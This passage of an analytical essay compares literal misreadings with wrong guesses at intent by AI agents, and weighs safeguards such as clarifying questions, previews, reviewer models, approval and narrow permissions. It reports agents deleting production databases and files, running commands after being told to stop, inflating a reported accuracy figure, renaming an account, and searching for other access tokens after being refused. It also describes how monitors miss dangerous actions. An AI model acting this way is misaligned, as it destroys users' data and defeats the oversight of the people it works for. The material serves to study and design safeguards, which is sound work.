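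Whoever deleted the edit, nobody could restore it because the backup failed. The raw footage survived, so the company can cut the season again, but that means redoing months of work. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* gives the original premiere as 22 November, and the broadcaster has moved it to 2027.

### How much a person watching could save

The deletions at PocketOS and on the developer's computer were both quick, but they differed in how much a person watching could have done. At PocketOS, a single request removed the whole volume, so no one could have stopped the deletion partway once the agent had sent the request.

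The agent deleted the developer's files one after another, so someone could have saved some of them by stopping it partway. If the rate was steady, it was deleting about 468 live files a second. Stopping it after ten seconds would have limited the loss to roughly 4,700 files, a tenth of the total, and stopping it after a minute would have limited it to about 28,000.

Those figures apply only if the watcher knew something was wrong, and at first neither deletion looked alarming. The developer had asked for a rebuilt test environment, so he would have expected a cleanup, and junctions look like ordinary folders. The PocketOS command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, and nothing in the command showed that the volume was the production database. Someone could have caught the error by opening each folder or looking up each volume, but checking would have taken longer than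 the deletion did.

Watching an agent also helps only if it stops when told to. Crane cites an earlier case in which a Cursor user at the keyboard clearly told the agent not to run anything. The agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. He says a member of Cursor's team attributed the incident to a bug in a mode meant to restrict what agents can do. Crane is an angry customer describing someone else's loss, so the details deserve some caution.

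The customer-list agent leaves more time to intervene, but not much. If each step takes 20 seconds, the nine steps between the deletion and the payment sync last three minutes. Even an owner who is awake could miss that chance by stepping away briefly.

### Delays and copies

A deletion can still be undone if the owner notices it and acts before the last copy is gone. The owner is unlikely to do that within nine seconds, but a system can keep the data for longer.

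Railway already did this for deletions made through its dashboard, the web page where people manage their projects. It kept a deleted volume for 48 hours in case the owner changed their mind. When a program sent the request directly, as at PocketOS, the deletion took effect immediately. Eleven days before that incident, another customer had asked for help after the same kind of deletion, in the support thread *Postgres volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Railway later recovered PocketOS's data from its disaster backups, so it might have been able to recover this customer's too, but nothing confirms that.

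After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs and delayed the removal of backups. shawn-gay (2026), in *Postgres DB Recovery*, describes deleting the wrong volume on 5 May. According to an automated reply, the owner could restore it within 48 hours through an emailed link. This user may have worked through the dashboard, so the thread doesn't prove that the change helped, but it does show that a delay can make the same mistake minor.

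The delay applies only to deleting volumes, so it doesn't protect against commands that delete data inside a database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad had run a command that removes a group of tables and everything that depends on them, which deleted data but left the volume in place. The user cited Railway's description of its disaster backups and asked for further help. Those who replied said that this was a different situation from PocketOS, and that Railway could do nothing without a backup made in advance.

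The customer-list agent's deletion is of this kind. The agent removes 400 records from a database that keeps running, so a host that retains deleted volumes for two days would have no deleted volume to restore. The firm can recover the records only because it has its own backup.

That backup needs to be somewhere the agent can't reach, because a copy that the same command can destroy protects against a broken disk but not against an agent. PocketOS stored its volume backups in the volume that the agent deleted, and the developer's agent removed his Git history along with other files. Ferreira, in *Claude Code deletes developers production setup including its database and snapshots*, describes another case in which an agent deleted the saved copies along with the original, and criticises that developer for giving the agent such broad permissions.

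The length of the delay matters most when an error is hard to see. Forty-eight hours is plenty for someone who notices within ten minutes, as Crane did. But if an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening, the delay ends at six on Sunday, before anyone returns to the office. With a literal misreading, the owner may also have a report that everything went well. The owner of the customer list might suspect nothing until a payment fails to arrive, possibly weeks later.

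Even if the owner checked on the first morning, keeping the deleted records for two days would not protect the payments, because the sync would already have cancelled them. The two-day delay would have to come before the sync cancelled the payments.

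## Whether errors from guessing intent are easier to contain

A literal misreading can spread, stay hidden and do irreversible damage. This counts against literal agents only if agents that guess at intent do better, so wrong guesses need to be judged on the same three points.

In an invented variation on the customer list example, the owner again writes, "Remove everyone without an email address, then send the renewal notice to the rest." One agent takes this literally and deletes the 400 records without email addresses. Another correctly leaves the database alone and takes the 400 customers off the mailing list. It then guesses that the owner wouldn't want them to miss their renewals, finds their phone numbers and texts them the notice. These customers already renew automatically by standing payment, so some of them now pay twice.

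| | Literal misreading: deleting the records | Wrong guess: texting the customers |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Confined to one database until the sync, nine steps later | Reaches 400 phones in one step |
| Visible | The deletion fits the word "remove" | Text messages appear nowhere in the instruction |
| Correctable | One restore before the sync, but 400 customers must renew after it | Nobody can recall the texts, but the firm can refund the extra payments |
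| Cause | The word "remove" | No phrase in the instruction |

In this case, the literal error stays contained for longer and is easier to trace, but a checker can notice the wrong guess more easily because it departs from the instruction's wording. Different details could reverse either result.

### How far wording limits an agent

In its favour, a strictly literal agent would never have sent the texts. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that wording can limit what an agent touches. They gave coding agents ordinary requests, such as tidying a folder, in test environments where the agents could do more than the user had authorised. For 76 scenarios, they wrote two prompts that differed only in whether they included a statement of what the agent was allowed to do.

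When GLM-4.6 ran in the agent program Claude Code, removing that statement raised the share of runs with an out-of-scope action from 0% to 17.1%. For two other models in the same program, the share rose by 17.2 and 11.9 percentage points. But the scenarios were hand-picked. When the researchers also randomly varied the prompt style, folder contents and other features, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 points.

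The choice of agent program made a bigger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

An instruction's wording can also make an error more widespread. Suppose an owner tells an agent to "cancel all duplicate orders", and the agent treats any two orders a customer places on the same day as duplicates. The agent has misread "duplicate", and the word "all" extends the error to every order in the system. "Everyone" had the same effect in the customer list. An agent less sure of its reading might have cancelled the obvious duplicates and left the others for the owner.

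The other advantages of literal misreadings are that the owner can trace the error to a phrase, reproduce it and reword the phrase. As the customer list showed, these advantages help only once the owner suspects an error, and they protect only later runs.

### When the purpose rules out the literal action

An agent that understands the purpose of a request can notice that the literal action would defeat it. *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that cancels a phone plan when asked to save money on it. This lowers the bill, but an agent that knew why people have phone plans would look for a cheaper one.

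Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, makes a broader case for agents that sometimes override instructions, starting from guide dogs. Trainers teach these dogs to refuse a command to walk forward when a car is coming. Mirsky describes a five-step model for artificial agents, developed with Stone:

1. Keep standing goals in mind, such as the person's safety.
2. Work out what the person wants now.
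3. Work out how the person expects to get it.
4. Check whether that plan conflicts with either set of goals.
5. Settle any conflict by suggesting another plan, asking for clarification or, if necessary, overriding the command.

In the customer-list example, the standing goal is to keep paying customers, and the immediate goal is a mailing to people with email addresses. Deleting the records would harm the first goal and do nothing for the second, so the agent would choose the narrower reading. This would prevent the error, leaving nothing to contain, which is the best argument for inferring intent. However, the agent would have to look up the payments before deleting anything and realise that the owner cared about them.

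The guide dog example also makes inference look safer than it sometimes is, because the dog's guess leads it to do less. If the dog is wrong about the car, its handler loses a few seconds. Mirsky imagines a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. If that robot is wrong about the fire, it has needlessly moved explosives outside the fence. Mirsky's paper is an argument and doesn't measure how often either kind of guess is wrong.

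### Guesses that add to the job

In tests of coding agents, guesses about intent often lead to work the user didn't request. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 real coding sessions off partway through and had another model play the user from there. In one test, the simulated user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow. A judge model found that Kimi K3 still edited, created or deleted files in 31 of the 100 sessions, compared with 15 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

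Some of these edits were trivial. A person checked ten of the judge's verdicts and disagreed with three. In all three, the agent had changed only comments or documents. Lim and Neo estimate from this check that the reviewer would accept about 55% of the judge's positive verdicts, although ten cases are too few for a precise figure.

In one session, Kimi noted in its reasoning that the user's message was a question but that "it might be inviting a solution", and then made an edit. A reviewer could trace the edit to that line if the agent program had saved the reasoning. Kimi didn't misread a word in the message, so the user has no wording to correct. The user could add "do not change any files", but that would prevent only this guess, and the next one might lead Kimi to send a message or install something.

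Extra actions can also escape a check of the finished work. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, found that agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks and created unrequested test or draft files in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. The agents still appeared to complete the work, and a check of the end result missed the additions. In *SNARE* (2026), about one in five harmless tasks led to unauthorised actions, but the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke such actions.

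These rates don't show how often agents guess wrongly, because an out-of-scope action can also come from a broad literal reading. In an example from Qu and colleagues, four agent products received the same request to tidy a folder, and three deleted `.env.old`, the only copy of some production passwords and keys. An agent might delete that file because it reads "tidy" as covering anything marked old, or because it guesses that the user no longer needs the file. The scoring rule marks the deletion as out of scope in either case.

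*Just Do It!?* gives an example that is just as hard to classify. GPT-5 received an ambiguous request to ensure that a proposal was accepted. It deleted the section on weaknesses and changed the reported accuracy from 37% to 95%. It could have been following the request literally, or guessing badly about how far the author was willing to go.

### The renamed account

A clearer case of an agent acting outside its task is the run described earlier from *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark set in a simulated software company. The agent was supposed to learn from Alex where the code was, copy it and start a server. It changed its own chat name to "Alex Turner", sent its question to the wrong colleague and waited 81 turns for a reply.

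According to Wang, Wen and colleagues, the agent was logged in as an administrator and renamed its own account instead of searching the staff directory. *TheAgentCompany*, however, describes the agent as renaming another user. After 22 minutes the run ended with no code copied and the account still under the wrong name.

The damage was slight. In 98 actions, the agent made two changes outside its own files and memory: the new account name and the misdirected message. Both were in a system the agent shared with others, so restoring the agent's saved state would not have undone either. An administrator could have changed the name back in moments.

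Anyone comparing the agent's actions with its task could also have easily spotted the rename, since asking a colleague a question doesn't normally involve renaming accounts. But no one was watching, and the agent kept waiting even after evidence of its mistake had appeared on its screen twice.

Nothing in the task explains why the agent renamed an account. *TheAgentCompany* says the agent invented a shortcut when it couldn't find the right person, so it may not have been guessing at anyone's intent. The task's author would have no phrase to correct and could only forbid renaming accounts, which few people would think to do in advance.

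### Errors that developers noticed

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real coding sessions. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer had objected to something the agent did. The agent misread the request in about 27% of these episodes, broke an explicit constraint in 38% and acted beyond the stated scope in 10%. An episode could belong to more than one category.

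In 44% of the misreadings, the developer had left something important out of the request. One agent, for example, took a request for pagination to mean a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, when the developer wanted controls for moving between pages. The agent could equally have been reading the word literally or guessing what the developer would like, and the category includes both kinds of error.

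Tang and colleagues found that in 90.5% of the episodes, developers wasted effort or lost trust but the agent did no irreversible damage to a system. This offers only limited reassurance about either kind of error, because the model's severity labels matched the experts' in just 64% of a sample of 100 episodes. The developers were also present to object, whereas an agent working overnight would get no such correction. The logs show a resolution in only 9.3% of episodes, and in more than 90% of those the developer had to correct the agent explicitly.

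The problems also persisted across neighbouring sessions in the same project. This suggests that errors often recur even when they are easy to fix for next time. It doesn't show that rewording instructions fails, because some developers may never have changed theirs.

### One instruction, many copies

Suppose the firm has 50 branches, each with its own database, and gives the same instruction to 50 copies of an agent. In one case, every copy reads the instruction the same way, and there is a 10% chance that this reading is wrong. In the other, each copy guesses independently and has a 10% chance of guessing wrongly.

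| | All copies share one reading | Each copy guesses independently |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of branches affected | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that at least one branch is affected | 10% | 99.5% |
| Chance that all 50 are affected | 10% | Almost zero |
| Chance of reproducing a known error in eight reruns | 100% | 57% |

The average damage is the same, but the shared misreading is much easier to diagnose. One rerun reproduces it, and one clean run after rewording is good evidence that the fix worked. With independent guesses, the owner would need 29 runs after rewording to have a 95% chance of catching an error that still occurred 10% of the time.

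But all 50 copies may have finished before anyone looks. If each branch has 400 customers without an email address, the firm has 20,000 cancelled payments, even though it can correct the instruction by rewording one sentence. The firm would do better if the copies ran on different nights and somebody noticed the first error.

Comparing branches may not reveal the error. If every copy deletes its records, all 50 branches report no customers without an email address, and the agreement looks like confirmation. If only five copies guess wrongly, their results differ from the other 45, which gives the owner a reason to investigate.

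Restarting a failed run can repeat a misreading too, as it would with the customer list. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

Copies of a model can take different literal readings of an ambiguous sentence, and a model can make the same wrong guess about intent every time. Three different products deleted `.env.old`, which suggests that even different agents can share an error, whatever its cause.

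### Prohibitions later in a run

An agent is predictable from its instructions only if it keeps following them. This matters for both remedies discussed here because both rely on prohibitions. The reworded customer-list instruction ends with "do not change any records", and the obvious way to prevent an unwanted guess is to forbid it.

Gamage (2026) tested how well models follow such rules in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML. Each model investigated a simulated website fault. Near the start, it read a file containing three requirements, such as including an incident number, and five prohibitions, such as not using bullet points. After 5 to 25 exchanges with the user, it had to write a report, which a program checked against the rules.

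The paper's headline result is that compliance with prohibitions fell while compliance with requirements held. The figures for the fall, from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, come from one prohibition, on bullet points, in one model, Mistral Large 3. Results for the other rules were mostly better.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
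| Begin with a set word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with a set phrase | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headings | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No use of "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Each percentage comes from 30 trials. Only four of the 12 models have results for separate rules over time, and those four differed a lot. Gemma 4 31B used bullet points in two of 363 trials. Qwen 3.5 broke the ban on bullet points increasingly often, but it also failed to end with the required phrase in more than half of its trials at every length.

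Gamage suggests that a model copies required phrases from its earlier answers but has nothing to copy when it has obeyed a prohibition. Once it has used a prohibited bullet point, it can copy that too. Models in the running-total experiment repeated their own errors in a similar way.

All eight rules concerned formatting, so the study can't show whether a ban on deleting records would fade in the same way. Models use bullet points by habit and may return to them once a ban on bullet points fades. Most agents have no habit of deleting customer records, but if an agent has taken "remove" to mean "delete", a ban on deletion may be the only thing preventing it.

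If prohibitions lose their effect during a long run, the argument that a literal agent stays predictable is weaker. This doesn't favour guessing, because an agent that guesses intent relies on the same prohibitions to limit its guesses. Such an agent might infer a forgotten prohibition from the purpose of the job, but it couldn't infer Gamage's formatting rules this way because they served no such purpose.

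### An experiment that would separate the errors

A search found no experiments that give literal and inferential agents the same ambiguous long tasks. Schneier and Raghavan claim more broadly that no benchmark scores whether a system did what its user meant. That is slightly overstated, because Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) scored something close to this in a block-building game in *When Contextual Inference Fails*.

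In the game, two simulated speakers sometimes leave the colour or number of blocks out of their instructions. The natural guess is to match the previous structure. That guess is always right with the first speaker, but right for only four of the second speaker's 12 incomplete instructions. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the natural guess between 89% and 98% of the time with the first speaker. With the second, they reported less confidence but made poor use of the chance to ask questions.

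A guess about intent that works for one author can fail for another who uses the same words. But Bila and colleagues varied the speaker, not the agent, and their models learned the right answer after each short task, which an agent working overnight does not.

A direct test could compare two versions of the same model, one told to act only on the wording of its instructions and the other to act on their likely purpose. Both would receive the same ambiguous instructions for long jobs, in separate copies of a simulated firm. The people giving the instructions would record what they meant beforehand. For each instruction, some would intend the narrow reading and others the broad one, so that neither version had a built-in advantage. Reviewers who saw the wording but not the intended meanings would decide whether each unwanted action fitted the wording.

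| Question | What to measure after each error |
|---|---|
| Did it stay local? | The number of records, people and outside systems affected at each later step |
| Was it visible? | The first step at which an observer objects, with and without knowing the intended meaning |
| Was it correctable? | The cost of a full repair at that step and at the end of the run |
| Would copies repeat it? | The share of reruns that make the same error |

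Researchers would also need to check that the two versions behaved differently, because an agent told to be literal may still guess. They could spell out the intended meaning in some runs to see which failures came from a lack of skill.

The test would have to be large. If people could contain 50% of one kind of error and 70% of the other, researchers would need about 93 independent errors of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If one run in ten produced an error, that would take about 930 runs per version. The runs would also need to cover many different instructions, because repeating one sentence 930 times would mostly measure how the model reads that sentence.

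## Questions, checks and limits that act before the damage

Until someone runs an experiment like that, an owner has little basis for choosing between a literal agent and one that guesses at intent. The owner can still set up safeguards meant to catch either kind of error before it reaches an outside system. For the customer list, those safeguards have to act before the payment sync at step 15.

### A question before the owner leaves

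An agent can tell the owner how it interprets the instruction while the owner is still at the desk. If it says "I will delete 400 records from the customer database, then send 8,600 notices", the owner will probably notice the misunderstanding and correct it in seconds. Saying "I will remove the 400 customers without an email address" wouldn't clear it up, because "remove" is the ambiguous word in the instruction. The agent has to look at the database before it can say exactly what will change, so the owner should stay for the first few steps, which only read data.

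In *Tell Me More!*, Qian, He and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to hold this conversation before the agent starts. It asks about missing details one at a time, suggests possible answers and gives the agent a fuller version of the request. The researchers wanted to prevent "fake success", in which an agent seems to finish a job but misses what the user intended. The model was more than 85% accurate at judging whether a task was vague, but 95 of the 108 test tasks were vague, so calling every task vague would have been 88% accurate. More usefully, the model recovered over 70% of the most important missing details.

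### When an answer comes too late

Some questions only come up once the work has started. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how useful an answer is at different points in a run. They took 84 task descriptions with some information removed and tested each in seven conditions. The agent got the complete description in one condition and never got the missing information in another. In the other five, a message from the user supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model usually needed with the complete description.

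The agents couldn't ask questions, so the results measure how much having the answer helps, not how well the agents ask. Four models made more than 6,000 runs. The table gives the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. A missing goal means the agent didn't know what to produce, and a missing input means it didn't know which file or data source to use.

| Task and missing information | Complete description | Answer at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | No answer |
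|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Tool use, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Software repair, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Software repair, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the tool-use tasks, an early answer about the goal helped almost as much as a complete description, but a late one didn't help. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% of the way through usually meant the first action. In software repair, answers kept much of their value to the end, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code it got wrong.

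According to the paper's abstract, an answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer. The software results contradict this, since even answers 90% of the way through a run helped. The clearest support for the abstract's claim is the fall from 33% to 25% for missing inputs in the tool-use tasks, or about two of 28 combinations of task and model. Timing had little effect in a third set of tasks, from *TheAgentCompany*, because the agents solved at most 29% of them even with complete descriptions.

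Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple bound. If C(t) is the share of the actions taken by time t that depend on the missing information, then

value of an answer at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

The bound treats all actions as equally important and none as reversible. Suppose the deletion is the only one of the first 16 actions in the customer-list run that depends on the meaning of "remove". Under the bound, an answer at step 16 could then keep up to 94% of its value, although the sync has already cancelled the payments by that point. The owner has to answer before the next effect that the firm can't reverse, whatever percentage of the run is complete.

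### How often agents ask

In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues gave three models a tool for asking the user questions and watched 100 sessions of each on incomplete office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Although GPT-5.2 asked the most, it succeeded in 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Claude.

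Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, made 285 incomplete task descriptions by removing information from complete ones, sometimes producing several versions of the same task. On the tool-use tasks in this collection, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% with complete descriptions, partly because the researchers had picked tasks that leading models could solve. Its score fell to 47% with information removed and rose to 78% when it could question a simulated user who knew the missing details.

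Agents asked questions much more often in this study, even on tasks from the same office benchmark. GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. The studies used different selections of tasks and different setups, so an owner can't assume that a model will ask just because it did elsewhere. Newer models are more capable than all of these and may behave differently.

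An agent's beliefs about the user also affect how often it asks questions. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting with it and that it should not guess, it asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and asking improved its score by 25.6 percentage points. When they told it that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124, and the improvement fell to 16.7 points. An agent that knows its owner is asleep might also ask less.

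Neither study tests the owner's sentence, which has two valid readings. Pu and colleagues deliberately exclude requests like it. They also discard cases in which removing information leaves a different but complete task, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users". An agent that finds all users has followed the shorter request exactly, so these discarded cases may be the closest in the collection to a literal misreading.

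One of their side results suggests that agents will ask fewer questions in such cases. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail could make them notice the gap. "Remove" also looks like a complete instruction, so nothing prompts the agent to ask what it means.

In everyday use, agents do stop to ask questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Those users were present to answer, so the findings may not apply to unattended runs.

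An agent with a question at 2 a.m. can still do the part of the job that doesn't depend on the answer. The 8,600 renewal notices are the same on either reading, so the agent could send them and leave the 400 customers alone until morning. The question would then delay only a small part of the job. If everything in a job depends on the answer, the agent loses a night's work by waiting.

### Acceptance criteria the agent did not write

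Before the run, the owner could also write down what must be true for the work to count as finished. Wang, Wen and colleagues divide a task specification into four parts: a test of the outcome, conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent may take and a budget. For the customer list, the outcome test might be that 8,600 people have received a notice. The misreading would pass that test, but a condition that the database never falls below 9,000 records would catch it if a program checks after each change and not only at the end.

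These criteria catch misreadings that affect something the owner thought to mention. They take a few minutes to write and occasionally raise a false alarm, for instance when a customer closes an account overnight and the count drops to 8,999. They stop working if the agent writes them itself, as it did with the check at step 58.

Written requirements also help other safeguards, including the monitor that Zhao and colleagues tested.

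### A preview of what will change

Before a large change, a program can list the records a command would affect without running the command. The list shows what the agent's interpretation would do, so it can expose an error even when the command matches the wording of the instruction. This takes only one extra query, but a person or another program has to check the list.

A preview that showed only a count wouldn't help with the customer list, because it would show 400, the number of people the owner expects the agent to remove. It would need to show that the agent was about to delete customer records, and preferably that 400 standing payments depended on them. A preview at PocketOS would have been just as useless if it had shown only the storage volume's identifier.

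People seem to read proposals that cover a whole job. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests to run individual actions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because users may reject a plan because they dislike the design, not because it is dangerous. Still, one preview of the whole job in the evening will probably get more attention than 58 separate requests.

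### A second model that reads the request

If nobody is available to read a preview, another model can compare each action with what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve an action, or tool results, where hostile text from a web page or file could influence it.

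Under the reviewer's rules, anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The system is designed to block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. It would also block an agent that was told "cancel my job" and picked the job with the most similar name. Both are errors of interpretation, but each could be either a broad literal reading or a bad guess.

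The review has two stages. A fast filter checks every action that reaches it, and a slower stage reasons about the ones it flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% and the full process 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, the filter missed 6.6% and the full process 17%. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

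If all 58 actions in the customer-list run went through review at those rates, the fast filter would wrongly block about five of them, while the full process would wrongly block about one action every four runs. An owner more worried about losing records than losing time might use the stricter fast filter for bulk deletions and the full process for everything else. Anthropic doesn't report testing that arrangement.

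In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but took a vague phrase as permission for it, which makes it less likely to catch literal misreadings. When a user had said "clean up the PR", for example, the reviewer took this as consent to overwrite the history of a shared project. The owner's sentence contains permission to remove people, so the reviewer might well accept the deletion. The system also leaves out query results, so the reviewer wouldn't see that the 400 customers had standing payments.

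The system guards against one agent passing a misreading to another by reviewing the order at the handoff, when it can still compare the order with the user's original words.

After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks a person. In a headless run, it ends the process instead. The owner of the customer list would find the job unfinished in the morning, but the 9,000 records would be intact if the reviewer had blocked the deletion.

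### Approval, and how people use it

With approval, a person does the review instead of a model. The person can know what the instruction's author meant, which no model can look up. Approval can therefore catch any misreading in principle, but in practice people stop checking what they approve.

Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. But the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and even the longest 0.1% lasted around 45 minutes, so these figures from late 2025 and early 2026 are weak evidence about people who leave an agent alone all night.

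By August 2026, users were approving 97% of requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether users were being careless, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, all of whom knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

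The study comes from a company promoting the automated system, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. The commands were also plainly dangerous, so the 89% isn't an estimate for actions that fit the user's words. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the results, Willison (2026) accepts that people can't stay alert through constant requests but points out that the reviewer still missed 11%. Anthropic itself recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

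People would pay more attention to approval requests if they received fewer of them. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer service were irreversible, so asking only about those would keep the number of requests low. But in the customer list example, that rule would stop the correct mailing and allow the deletion, because the firm has a backup. The owner would do better to also require approval for bulk deletions of live records, and to approve the mailing in advance.

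An approval request made overnight blocks any work that depends on it until someone wakes up and answers. An owner who wants the work done by morning therefore has a reason to turn the requests off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

### Narrow permissions and delayed deletion

Permissions apply however the agent interprets its instructions. If the agent's account can read customer records and send mail but can't delete anything, the records stay in place whether the agent misreads "remove" or guesses that the owner wants a tidier database. The attempt at step 6 would also produce an error message, which this misreading otherwise never does.

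An agent may respond to the error by looking for another way to get access. One agent in Anthropic's incident log was refused access partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens, much as the PocketOS agent found one in an unrelated file. Narrow permissions therefore work only if the agent can't reach broader ones. They also take time to set up, and they can't block a misreading that needs the same permission as the correct reading. If the owner had asked the agent to remove duplicate customers, it would have needed permission to delete records whichever way it read the request.

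Willison favours this approach over relying on reviewers, and hopes to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. He worries mainly about hostile instructions hidden in what an agent reads, but the same limits apply to an accidental misreading.

Delayed deletion, which Railway extended after the PocketOS incident, is the last safeguard before the damage becomes permanent. For the customer list, it would help only if the payment system waited too and somebody noticed the error in time. The delay might also mean an extra day or two of charges for a customer who really has left.

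### Which controls might have reached past failures

Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and recorded, for each run, which controls could have detected the error and acted on the part of the system it affected. They could count more than one control for the same run.

| Control | Failures it could have reached |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
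| Task contract fixed at the start | 67% |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 43% |
| Rule for stopping a stalled run | 40% |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Limits on actions during the run | 32% |

Claude made all of these judgments from transcripts, including the conclusion that an independent judge, often another language model, would have reached the most failures. Nobody reran the agents with any of the controls in place, so the table doesn't show how many failures a control would have prevented. In 92 of the runs, no agent changed a shared or outside system, so those runs provide no evidence about whether a control would stop a payment or a deletion in time.

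The ranking still makes some sense for misreadings. A contract fixed at the start gives later checks something to compare against, and a judge that reads neglected evidence might detect the standing payments. Anthropic's reviewer, however, is designed never to receive tool results. Including them would give it that evidence but also expose it to hostile text, and Anthropic found that performance fell when it included them along with the agent's messages.

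Restoring the agent's own saved state would have been enough in only 35 of these runs, mainly because a restored agent would often have repeated the fault. Yet saved states count as a reaching control in one run, probably because they can't detect errors. Someone has to find the fault before they know when to restore and what to change.

### Three checks before the sync

Suppose the firm runs three checks between the deletion at step 6 and the sync at step 15, and each has a probability r of catching the error. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one catches it is

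1 − (1 − r)³

That is about 9% with r at 0.03 and about 53% with r at 0.22. I took these values from a monitor that Zhao and colleagues tested. Without written requirements, it caught 3% of the failures that came from ignored requirements, and with them it caught 22%. The values are only illustrative, because the monitor was judging whether a command-line run was already past recovery, and nobody has measured how often a check catches a misread "remove".

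If each check has a 0.22 chance of catching the error, the firm would need ten checks to have a 90% chance of catching it, but only nine steps come before the sync. Delaying the sync until the next evening would allow more checks, including a morning count of the records.

The checks are probably not independent if they all use the same wording. If all three read the owner's sentence as the agent did, they will all pass the deletion. Suppose this happens half the time, and in the other half each check has a 44% chance of catching the error, which keeps the average at 22%. The chance that at least one of the three catches it is then about 41%, compared with 53% if the checks were independent. If the checks always agree with one another, the chance stays at 22%, and the second and third checks add nothing.

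The test with paid testers offers some evidence that the same dangerous commands are hard for both people and the automated reviewer to recognise. The reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people caught only six of those, or 5%. They caught 15% of the commands that the reviewer also caught. Adding human approval to the reviewer would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

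Three different checks would be a better use of the same effort. The first could compare the command with the owner's sentence, the second count the customer records, and the third look for payments linked to anything the agent is about to delete. The count doesn't depend on the meaning of "remove", so it can catch a mistake that the comparison misses.

Wang, Wen and colleagues use a similar calculation to show why repair matters over a long run. In their model, each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error into a sound run, and each later step has a 5% chance of making the error irreversible. Without repair, about one run in ten avoids irreversible failure for 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error, about six in ten do. These numbers are also invented. A misreading that produces no signal would almost never be repaired unless a check revealed it.

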